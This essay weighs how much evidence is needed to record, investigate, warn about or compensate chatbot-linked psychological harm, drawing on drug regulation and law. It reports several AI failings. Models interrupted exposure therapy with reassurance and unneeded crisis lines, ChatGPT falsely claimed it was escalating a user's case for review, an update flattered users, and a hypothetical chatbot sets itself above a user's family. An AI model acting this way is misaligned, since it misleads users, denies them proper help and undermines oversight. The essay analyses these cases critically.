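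Caution can also interfere with treatment. In prolonged exposure therapy, people with trauma deliberately relive a painful memory under guidance, and stopping to calm them can keep the therapy from working. Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, tested four models on 250 scenarios from this therapy. The models acknowledged feelings almost perfectly, but in the most severe scenarios three of them scored 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. They calmed patients in the middle of the exercise, offered false reassurance and inserted crisis lines where a therapist would not have. The researchers blame safety training, though poor knowledge of the therapy could produce some of these mistakes. A panel of language models did the scoring, and no patients took part.

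*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of what chatbots do after offering help. It used 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help at first, and in 99.7% of cases they did so in their first reply. They then differed widely in how long they persisted. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01.

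When users refused outside help, Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its advice but asked about their safety in only 2% of its replies. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety every time but urged outside help in fewer than 3% of those replies, although in 76% of conversations it recommended help again after the user changed the subject. It isn't obvious which approach is better. In general, the chatbots that dropped the subject soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. Across all 17 chatbots, only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be. A developer that always treated a crisis number as the safe choice could therefore push outside help too hard or not hard enough.

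### Benefits that a false alarm would remove

Some users would lose a good deal if companies or regulators restricted chatbots on weak evidence. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* had a disability and used ChatGPT to save her energy for the people in her life. She said that without it she would have been "more alone and more sad" and would not have had a full social calendar.

There is broader evidence of short-term benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an experiment in which a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. If that were true of even a small fraction of users elsewhere, a badly designed restriction could lead to deaths.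 But these reports are users' own judgements about what would have happened without the app, and we should treat them as cautiously as a family's judgement that a chatbot caused a death.

Benefits for mental illness look modest and may not last. Suhas BN and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants, which found small reductions in depression and anxiety but no substantial effect three months later. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) adds that companions can help isolated people feel heard, but heavy, dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, especially for people with little other support. Companions may therefore pose the greatest risk to the same users they could help most.

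In the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, participants became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks, which weakens the argument about lost benefits for ordinary users. The trial provides less evidence about isolated people who rely on an AI companion, because 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity.

Taking away someone's companion can hurt more than never providing one. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users held digital funerals when the companion app Soulmate shut down. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes similar distress when Replika scaled back its romantic features. Such grief is one of the harms of withdrawing a product by mistake, though it doesn't prove that the product was good for people.

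### Surveillance and stigma

People or software must read harmless conversations to find the harmful ones. If a company handled 100 million conversations a day, the detector in the example would flag about 1.1 million, of which a million would be harmless. If employees or contractors checked every flagged conversation, they would read many private confessions for no benefit.

Some users already object to such reviews. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two users allege that outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent. No court has ruled on that allegation.

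Companies can also report flagged conversations to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. According to *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026), an arrest report states that Claude's safety systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office and that a human review followed, though Anthropic had not confirmed the case. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for judging that number. Nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 was too many or too few without knowing how many of the referrals involved a real danger.

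These cases concern violence towards others, but a system that looks for suicidal or delusional users would raise the same problem. The disabled woman in *Beyond the Single Turn* avoided the American crisis line partly because she feared a police welfare check. People who expect a chatbot to report them may stop confiding in it, and the company would then see fewer signs of danger even if just as many users were in danger.

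A label can also harm the person who receives it. If a hospital recorded "AI psychosis" for a man who had only picked up an odd theory, the label could affect his job, his treatment and how seriously his family took him. Broadening the definition of harm, known as concept creep, may also make people feel worse if they learn to see themselves as injured.

### Earlier alarms about new media

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. The US Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a strict code of self-censorship. Many of the troubled children Wertham had worked with read comics, but so did nearly all other American children. Decades later, the historian Carol Tilley examined his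 papers and found that he had altered and exaggerated some of his cases.

The argument over video games lasted longer. In 2019 the psychologists Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein published a study of 1,004 British teenagers, using an analysis they had fixed in advance. They found no link between playing violent games and the teenagers' aggression, as rated by their carers. Other researchers still report small links, but the evidence has not supported the early fear that games were turning players into killers.

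Past media scares, such as the one over comic books, are a good reason to distrust a collection of vivid cases without a comparison group. They are weaker evidence that alarm about chatbots is mistaken, because a list of media scares includes only the alarms that turned out to be wrong. People were also alarmed about cigarettes, and they were right. Chatbots also differ from comic books in that they can respond to a user's delusion at any hour and remember it later, so we can't infer much about them from the failure to find harm from comics.

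### Faults that reach everyone

A fault in a model can affect every user, while a therapist with a bad habit can hurt only the patients she sees. If a fault injured one in every million weekly ChatGPT users each week, about 11,700 injuries would occur during a three-month wait for better evidence.

New versions can also change behaviour without anyone outside the company noticing. Nepal and colleagues tested five pairs of consecutive models, and in every pair the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence in recommending help fell by about half. The change might be an improvement for some users, but a developer that tested only the first reply would have missed it. Test results for the first reply can also differ. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress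 but often failed to refer users to help.

OpenAI caught the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but milder or slower faults may last much longer. Allan Brooks, who is suing the company over the delusions he says ChatGPT encouraged, gave his transcripts to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI. A user who believed this might never have contacted anyone, and his case would have gone uncounted.

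### Injuries in people who were already ill

More than half of the people who described their own experiences in the Human Line Project accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Excluding anyone with a history of mental illness, because the illness is an obvious alternative explanation, would therefore discard most of those accounts before anybody had looked at the evidence.

A count that excluded people with a past illness would also miss those most likely to be injured. Suppose that among 10,000 people with a past illness, 100 would relapse in a year without chatbots and 150 with them. Among 10,000 people with no such history, 2 would fall ill without chatbots and 3 with them. Chatbots would have injured 51 people, and the count would include at most one of them.

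American courts have some ways to avoid this mistake. Ramakrishnan discusses a case in which a child with an existing mental illness dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot, where the evidence on cause could easily be unclear. He points out that judges are often lenient about proof of cause when there is strong evidence of carelessness. One appeals court's rule lets a jury infer that a careless act caused an accident if the act was careless because it made that kind of accident more likely.

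Copying that leniency directly into a count would be a mistake, because a company's carelessness makes its chatbot a more likely cause only to the extent that the carelessness raised the user's risk. The leniency makes sense in a lawsuit, where someone has to bear the loss and a careless company deserves less benefit of the doubt.

### Drug warnings that came late

Medicine has a much better reporting system than AI does, but it is still slow. Igho Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) studied 462 medicines that companies or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013 because of harmful reactions. The median delay between the first report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years. Some delay is reasonable because most single reports turn out to mean little. The study also covered only drugs whose dangers were eventually confirmed.

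The painkiller Vioxx shows how an alternative explanation can prolong the wait. In 2000 its maker, Merck, published a trial of more than 8,000 patients in which people on Vioxx had about four times as many heart attacks as people on an older drug, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. This was possible, just as an ill user might have become worse without a chatbot. But Peter Jüni and colleagues later combined the trials available by the end of 2000 and found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attack. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004. David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, although not all occurred during the delay.

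Researchers could settle whether Vioxx caused heart attacks because they had randomised trials in which some participants had them. No chatbot trial is large enough to settle whether chatbots cause psychosis, so a similar mistake could last longer.

### Who pays and who has the evidence

The people who choose a threshold usually don't bear the full consequences of both mistakes. A false positive can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and redesign for the developer, while the user and her family bear most of the harm from a missed injury. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive for society, but a false positive is nine times as bad as a miss for the company. Society's threshold for counting a case would be a 0.1 probability that the injury is real, and the company's would be 0.9, so a company that followed its own interests would ignore every case in between.

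Outsiders have lopsided incentives too. A newspaper that blames a chatbot for a death gains readers and may lose little if the claim proves wrong. An official is more likely to face an inquiry for permitting a dangerous product than for taking a useful one away from a disabled woman.

The developer also has most of the evidence. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. In a case like hers, the chat log may be the only record of what the person was thinking. A family may be able to get one log, but only the company can compare it with millions of others.

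Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages companies from using this advantage. Any company may hesitate to look for dangers that would hurt sales. Research into a risk can also help plaintiffs prove causation and show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of drugs and cars are also tempted to avoid such research, but regulators require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks the temptation is probably stronger in AI because it has no comparable system.

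Outside experts can only partly fill the gap. He notes that many independent testers used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them. The testers also depend on those developers for access to the models, so they have a reason not to offend the developers.

There is some evidence against this. OpenAI published its estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning or psychosis, and Anthropic's researchers published unflattering figures about Claude. Research can also help a company in court. In its defence against the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI cites its safety testing as evidence that it took reasonable care. The incentive Ramakrishnan describes is therefore only one of several, and he accepts that narrow self-interest doesn't explain everything these companies do. But a company can still choose which results to publish, and it can avoid producing alarming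 figures about delusions by never looking for them.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could reverse part of this incentive by making developers who injure someone pay extra damages if they failed to investigate or disclose the harm, or failed to hire independent investigators. He doubts that this would be enough on its own.

### Are misses always worse?

We should not always prefer false alarms to missed cases, even though a missed case can end in death and a false alarm may mean only an unwanted crisis number. If we treated a miss as infinitely worse, the formula would give a threshold of zero, and we would count every unhappy person who had ever used a chatbot. We could not use that count to tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

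Many small harms can also outweigh fewer large ones. In the screening example, the detector catches 80 harmful conversations and raises 999 false alarms. If each false alarm did a tenth as much damage as a miss, the false alarms together would do as much damage as about 100 misses. Screening would then do more harm than good, because it prevents only 80 misses.

False alarms can also cause misses. Hospital monitors sound so many false alarms that staff learn to respond slowly or not at all. Similarly, a reviewer who finds 93 of every 100 flagged conversations harmless may skim past a harmful one.

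A false alarm can itself cause serious harm. Many pregnant women took Bendectin for morning sickness until 1983, when its maker stopped selling it because of lawsuits claiming it caused birth defects. Large studies found that it didn't. After the withdrawal, more women went to hospital with severe pregnancy sickness. American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

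A warning about antidepressants is closer to the chatbot cases. In 2004 the Food and Drug Administration reviewed trials with more than 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo, and none died by suicide. The agency required a prominent warning. Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) found that antidepressant use among adolescents then fell by almost a third relative to the earlier trend, while an indirect measure of suicide attempts rose by about a fifth. Critics dispute the quality of that measure, and deaths by suicide did not detectably change. The risk was real, but the warning may also have frightened some families away from a treatment their children needed.

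## Should every decision require the same strength of evidence?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could put a warning on antidepressants without proving that they had harmed any particular child, but a family suing over its own child's injury would have needed that proof. People who make decisions about chatbots can also demand more evidence for some decisions than for others, or they can use one threshold for everything.

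### The case for one threshold

If every company, hospital and researcher used the same threshold, their figures would be comparable and they would have less room to pick a convenient standard. Without a shared threshold, a developer could demand near-certainty before counting a delusion, while a campaign group could count every complaint.

*Public Trust in Science* (Boulicault and Schroeder, 2021) connects shared standards of evidence with public trust. In its example, a scientist who worries about wild bees reports that an insecticide is killing them once she is 90% sure. Someone more worried about losing crops might want near-certainty, and so has reason to doubt her report even if they accept that she knows more about bees. The paper discusses the philosopher Stephen John's proposed solution, which is for scientists to use one fixed, high standard in public, so that whatever they report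 is certain enough for almost everyone.

Research on social media shows how different standards of evidence can cause confusion. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared what three American bodies had published about social media and teenagers. The Surgeon General's office found too little evidence that the platforms were safe and wanted to limit children's access. The National Academies found no proof in the research that social media changed adolescents' health across the population, and cautioned against strict age limits. The three bodies shared less than 1% of their sources, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the Surgeon General's office also wanted evidence that the platforms were safe, while the National Academies were looking for proof of harm.

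### The case for several

By the threshold formula, a decision that does little damage when it is wrong needs less evidence. If every decision had to meet the threshold for punishing a company, nobody could record the early reports that lead to discoveries, but if the threshold were low enough for recording those reports, companies could be punished because of a rumour.

A fixed high standard can also be unfair to people about whom there is little data. Elabbar, in *Varying evidential standards as a matter of justice*, makes this argument about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which in practice leaves out most reports by charities and local people. It therefore reaches many findings about regions with plenty of research and few about the rest. Similarly, evidence of injuries to users of a small companion app that keeps no logs would rarely meet a high standard. Elabbar distinguishes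 a negative finding from no finding, and readers could easily mistake a missing finding for evidence that the app is safe.

These arguments are compatible if each decision has its own threshold and everyone making that decision uses the same one. Two registers would then record the same kinds of case, even though a court would require more evidence than either. The farmer objected to a standard that depended on the scientist's own values, and a fixed threshold for each decision would avoid that.

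### How drug safety works

Drug regulators already use several thresholds. A doctor, patient or company can start the process by reporting a suspected reaction, without having to prove anything. The FDA's database received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026).

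Analysts then search the reports for signals, often by checking whether a reaction comes up unusually often with one drug. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 reports about a drug mention delusions, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports about all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is:

**(30/1,000) / (500/100,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6**

A common rule of thumb is to look more closely if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation. A ratio of 6 doesn't mean six times the risk, because the reports don't show how many people took each drug, and news coverage can prompt more reports. For chatbots, the method could pick out an app whose users reported delusions unusually often. It would miss a fault that all chatbots shared, since each one's ratio would be about 1.

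Reviewers next read the cases and look for other evidence, such as trials. The FDA's *Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes for Approved Drugs, Biologics, and Medical Devices* (2008) requires a company to add a warning as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", even if the evidence would not show that the drug more likely than not causes the reaction. Listing a side effect without a warning requires only "some basis to believe" there is a link. The agency adds that accepting a new warning doesn't necessarily mean the drug has harmed anyone. If a drug's risks turn out to exceed its benefits, the company may withdraw it or the regulator may remove it from sale.

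Regulators can also reverse a warning. Three weight-loss drugs, Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound, carried warnings about suicidal thoughts from when they were approved for obesity. Psychiatric News' *FDA Asks Companies to Remove Suicide Risk Warning From GLP-1 RA Labels* explains that other weight-loss medicines carried the same warning because of reports from patients. A Reuters search in 2023 found 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour among people taking these or similar drugs, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*. The FDA then reviewed 91 trials, in which 60,338 people took the drugs and 47,572 took a placebo, and found no increase in risk (The Washington Times, 2026). In January the FDA (2026) asked the companies to remove the warnings. The 265 reports were reason enough to investigate, but they could not be counted as injuries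 caused by the drugs.

The consumer group Public Citizen argued that a drug company should need less evidence to be allowed to warn of a risk than to be required to. The FDA refused to set two standards, because too many warnings can put people off useful medicines or distract them from more important dangers. Public Citizen's position seems better suited to chatbots at present, because there is much less evidence about them than about drugs, and a developer can remove an on-screen warning within hours. But a developer shouldn't be able to use a vague early warning as a defence for leaving a known fault in place.

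### Standards of proof in law

The law also requires more evidence for more serious consequences. American civil courts usually award compensation if a claim is more likely than not to be true. A California jury needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud before it can punish a defendant with extra damages. The FDA needs only reasonable evidence to require a warning, but an American agency that penalises a company after a formal hearing usually has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred.

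A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* discusses the philosopher Larry Laudan's complaint that this standard acquits many guilty people. Most legal systems accept those acquittals in order to convict fewer innocent people. This reason for a strict standard is much weaker when the only consequence of a finding is an entry in a register.

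### An illustrative ladder for chatbots

The ladder below is an illustration built from these precedents. No court, regulator or company has adopted it.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Harm covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a report | An account that names the chatbot, the effect and rough dates | All three kinds | Staff of a public register |
| Investigate | A specific reason to suspect the chatbot, or several similar reports | All three kinds, if serious or widespread | The developer and an independent panel |
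| Change a model | Repeated faulty behaviour with a plausible path to harm | All three kinds, even if nobody has been injured | The developer, or a regulator if it refuses |
| Warn users | Reasonable evidence that chatbots cause or worsen the harm in some people | Serious psychological harm, or widespread relational or epistemic harm | A regulator, or the developer voluntarily |
| Restrict or withdraw a product | The product more likely than not does more harm than good | The same as for a warning | A regulator, with a right of appeal |
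| Pay damages | A fault or defect more likely than not caused this person's injury | Injuries that the law recognises | A court |
| Punish | Clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages, or proof beyond a reasonable doubt for a crime | Harm from malicious, reckless or criminal conduct | A court |

The decisions run roughly from those where a mistake is least serious to those where it is most serious, but a case doesn't have to go through them in order. A court could compensate one person for an injury too rare to justify a general warning. A developer could change a model before anyone reported a problem. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with simulated users who had particular psychiatric vulnerabilities, and scored the replies on 13 kinds of risk. Concerning behaviour built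 up over a conversation, and intervening early reduced it. Those results could justify changing a model, but not paying damages, because the users were not real.

Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University make a related proposal, which they call "minimum viable evidence". According to the University of Cambridge, policymakers and researchers would start testing remedies for a suspected harm before anyone had proved its cause. Members of the public, affected communities or a rapid "science court" of experts would decide how much evidence was enough.

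### Three cases on the ladder

The physics case meets the first two thresholds easily. The woman spent nine days in hospital, and seventy nights of transcripts give investigators a specific reason to suspect the chatbot. If replays showed that the model kept endorsing unchecked discoveries and telling users that their families wanted to suppress those discoveries, the developer should change the model, even if the woman would have fallen ill anyway. Her case could help justify a warning or a restriction but could not justify either by itself. She would probably not win damages on the present evidence, because bipolar disorder could also explain her illness. Punishing the company would require further evidence, such as messages in which managers discussed the danger and chose to ignore it.

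The student who stopped ringing her brother is a milder, relational case. A register could record her brother's report, but one such report is little reason to investigate, since students drift away from their families for many reasons. Several hundred similar reports about one app would be a better reason. If her log showed the chatbot telling her that it understood her better than her brother did, the developer should change that behaviour. Neither sibling could recover damages, because the law doesn't compensate siblings for growing apart.

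Suppose the tenant who wrongly believes he may stop paying rent has not yet missed a payment. The harm so far is purely epistemic. He has lost no money, sleep or friends, but he now dismisses everyone who corrects him. The cause is clearer than in the other two cases, because investigators can see in the log where he got the idea. They could also put the same question to the chatbot a hundred times and count the wrong answers. A high count would justify changing the model and warning users about its legal advice. But a court would have no injury to compensate unless he acted on the belief and lost his home. Unlike the physics case, which is limited by weak evidence of cause, this one is limited by how little he has lost so far.

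### A lower threshold for minors

Missing an injury may be worse when the user is a child. A thirteen-year-old who never learns to make friends could feel the effects for decades, and she can't consent to the risk as an adult can. JCOTS cites research showing that impulse control and critical thinking are still developing at that age, and a survey in which 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to trust what chatbots told them. It also describes a test of 25 chatbots with simulated adolescent health emergencies, in which general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion apps 22% of the time.

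However, the evidence on minors is thin, and a lower threshold would let more weak studies influence policy. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI and young people needs to correct the recurring faults of earlier internet research. Some teenagers also benefit. In a survey that JCOTS cites, nearly 40% of teenage users of AI companions said they had used social skills practised with the AI in real relationships. A rule for minors also requires companies to identify them, but teenagers can get around many age checks, and the checks can mean collecting more data about everyone.

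A lower threshold makes sense for investigating, changing a model and warning users, because these steps are fairly easy to reverse. Lowering it takes account of the harm a missed case could do without overstating the evidence. The argument is weaker for bans, such as Character.AI's 2025 ban on open-ended chats for minors, because a mistaken ban could take support away from the most isolated teenagers. The threshold for damages should stay the same, because a company shouldn't have to pay for an injury it probably didn't cause. A child's age may still be a reason to award more when the company is liable.

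Developers could avoid some age checks by giving everyone the safer settings at first. JCOTS suggests limiting sycophancy and excluding romantic conversation by default, and requiring an account for more intimate features. Parents could control the accounts of children who identified themselves as minors, but a child who lied about her age could still turn those features on.

### Who has to produce the logs?

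A user who has to prove what a chatbot told her may need a log that only the developer holds. Courts have eased the burden of proof in comparable situations. Ramakrishnan describes the "heeding presumption", under which courts presume that people whom a company failed to warn would have followed a proper warning. He also cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and his young son drowned in a hotel pool with no lifeguard and nobody saw how it happened. The Supreme Court of California required the hotel to show that its failure had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard might have saved them and would at least have been a witness.

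A developer that deletes a log after a complaint is like the hotel, since it has also removed the evidence. But making developers disprove causation in every case would go too far. Thousands of users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and a developer could rarely prove that its chatbot played no part in a particular death, so it could have to pay for deaths its chatbot didn't cause.

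A narrower rule would require the developer to give the log to the user, or to her family if they have legal authority. If the developer refused, or had deleted the log after learning of a serious injury, the court would presume that the user's account of the conversation was accurate. She would still have to prove the rest of her case, including her medical history, because she has access to those records.

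The main drawback of keeping logs as evidence is the loss of privacy. *An Echo Chamber of One* warns that logging has to be balanced against the sensitivity of conversations about mental health. JCOTS recommends that minors' accounts keep no data between chats by default, which protects children but deletes evidence that some of their families would need. Developers would store everyone's private conversations indefinitely if the law penalised every missing log, but they would have a reason to keep nothing if it never did. Ramakrishnan notes a similar incentive when developers choose how to release a model. It is often harder to trace an injury to a model that anyone can download than to one that runs on the developer's servers, so a downloadable release can expose the developer to less legal risk even though it is more dangerous.

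One compromise is for developers to keep logs for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and longer only when somebody reports a serious injury. Users could save or delete their own logs, and courts would not hold those deletions against the developer. For accounts that keep no conversations, the developer could record only the length of each session and any safety flags. A family would then have some evidence of heavy use, but not of what the chatbot wrote.

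Orben and Matias propose that regulators should need less evidence to start testing remedies if a company obstructs independent research and is not open about its own safety tests. This seems fair for a trial of a break reminder, but it would be a poor rule for awarding damages, because a company's secrecy doesn't make it much more likely that its chatbot injured a particular person.

### Keeping the levels separate

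People may quote a count that meets only the weakest standard of evidence as if it met the strongest. A headline about 10,000 recorded reports could easily become one about 10,000 victims. Leaving the reports unpublished would be worse, since researchers could not look for signals in them. Morrin and colleagues handled the problem well by stating the limits of their 185 accounts in their paper's abstract.

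Developers may also stop at the easiest step. A company could quietly fix a model without finding out whether the old version had hurt anyone, or add a warning without fixing the fault. One commenter on the FDA's rule similarly feared that companies would delay warnings by claiming that the rule required stronger evidence of cause first. Deadlines and published reasons for closing a case would help. A proposed Virginia law, SB 796, would require large operators to report deaths, suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies linked to their chatbots within 15 days.

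The third danger is that categories drift. Staff who have seen many mild cases may start to record milder ones, so that the total rises even though users are no worse off. Five reporting rules would reduce these problems:

1. Publish every count with its definition, including the kind of harm, the minimum severity and the dates.
2. Report each level of evidence separately, and never add unverified reports to confirmed cases.
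3. Give the exposure, or state that nobody knows it.
4. List what happened to earlier cases, including those that reviewers rejected and warnings that regulators withdrew.
5. Number each version of the definition, and when it changes, apply the old and new versions to the same sample of cases.

Estimates of total harm also need a grade. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* grades them by whether they come from direct measurement, a combination of partial sources, or expert judgment. It recommends giving no estimate if the plausible range is wider than a factor of 100.

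An invented entry shows how the rules would work. "From January to March, the register received 400 reports of delusions that lasted at least a month and began or worsened during chatbot use (definition 2). Reviewers rated 12 as probably caused by a chatbot and 150 as possibly caused by one, and could not assess the other 238. The chatbots had about 300 million weekly users. Under definition 1, which required a hospital stay, there would have been 90 reports." A journalist could still write that chatbots had caused delusions in 400 people, but readers could check the entry and see that reviewers had rated only 12 cases as probably caused by a chatbot.
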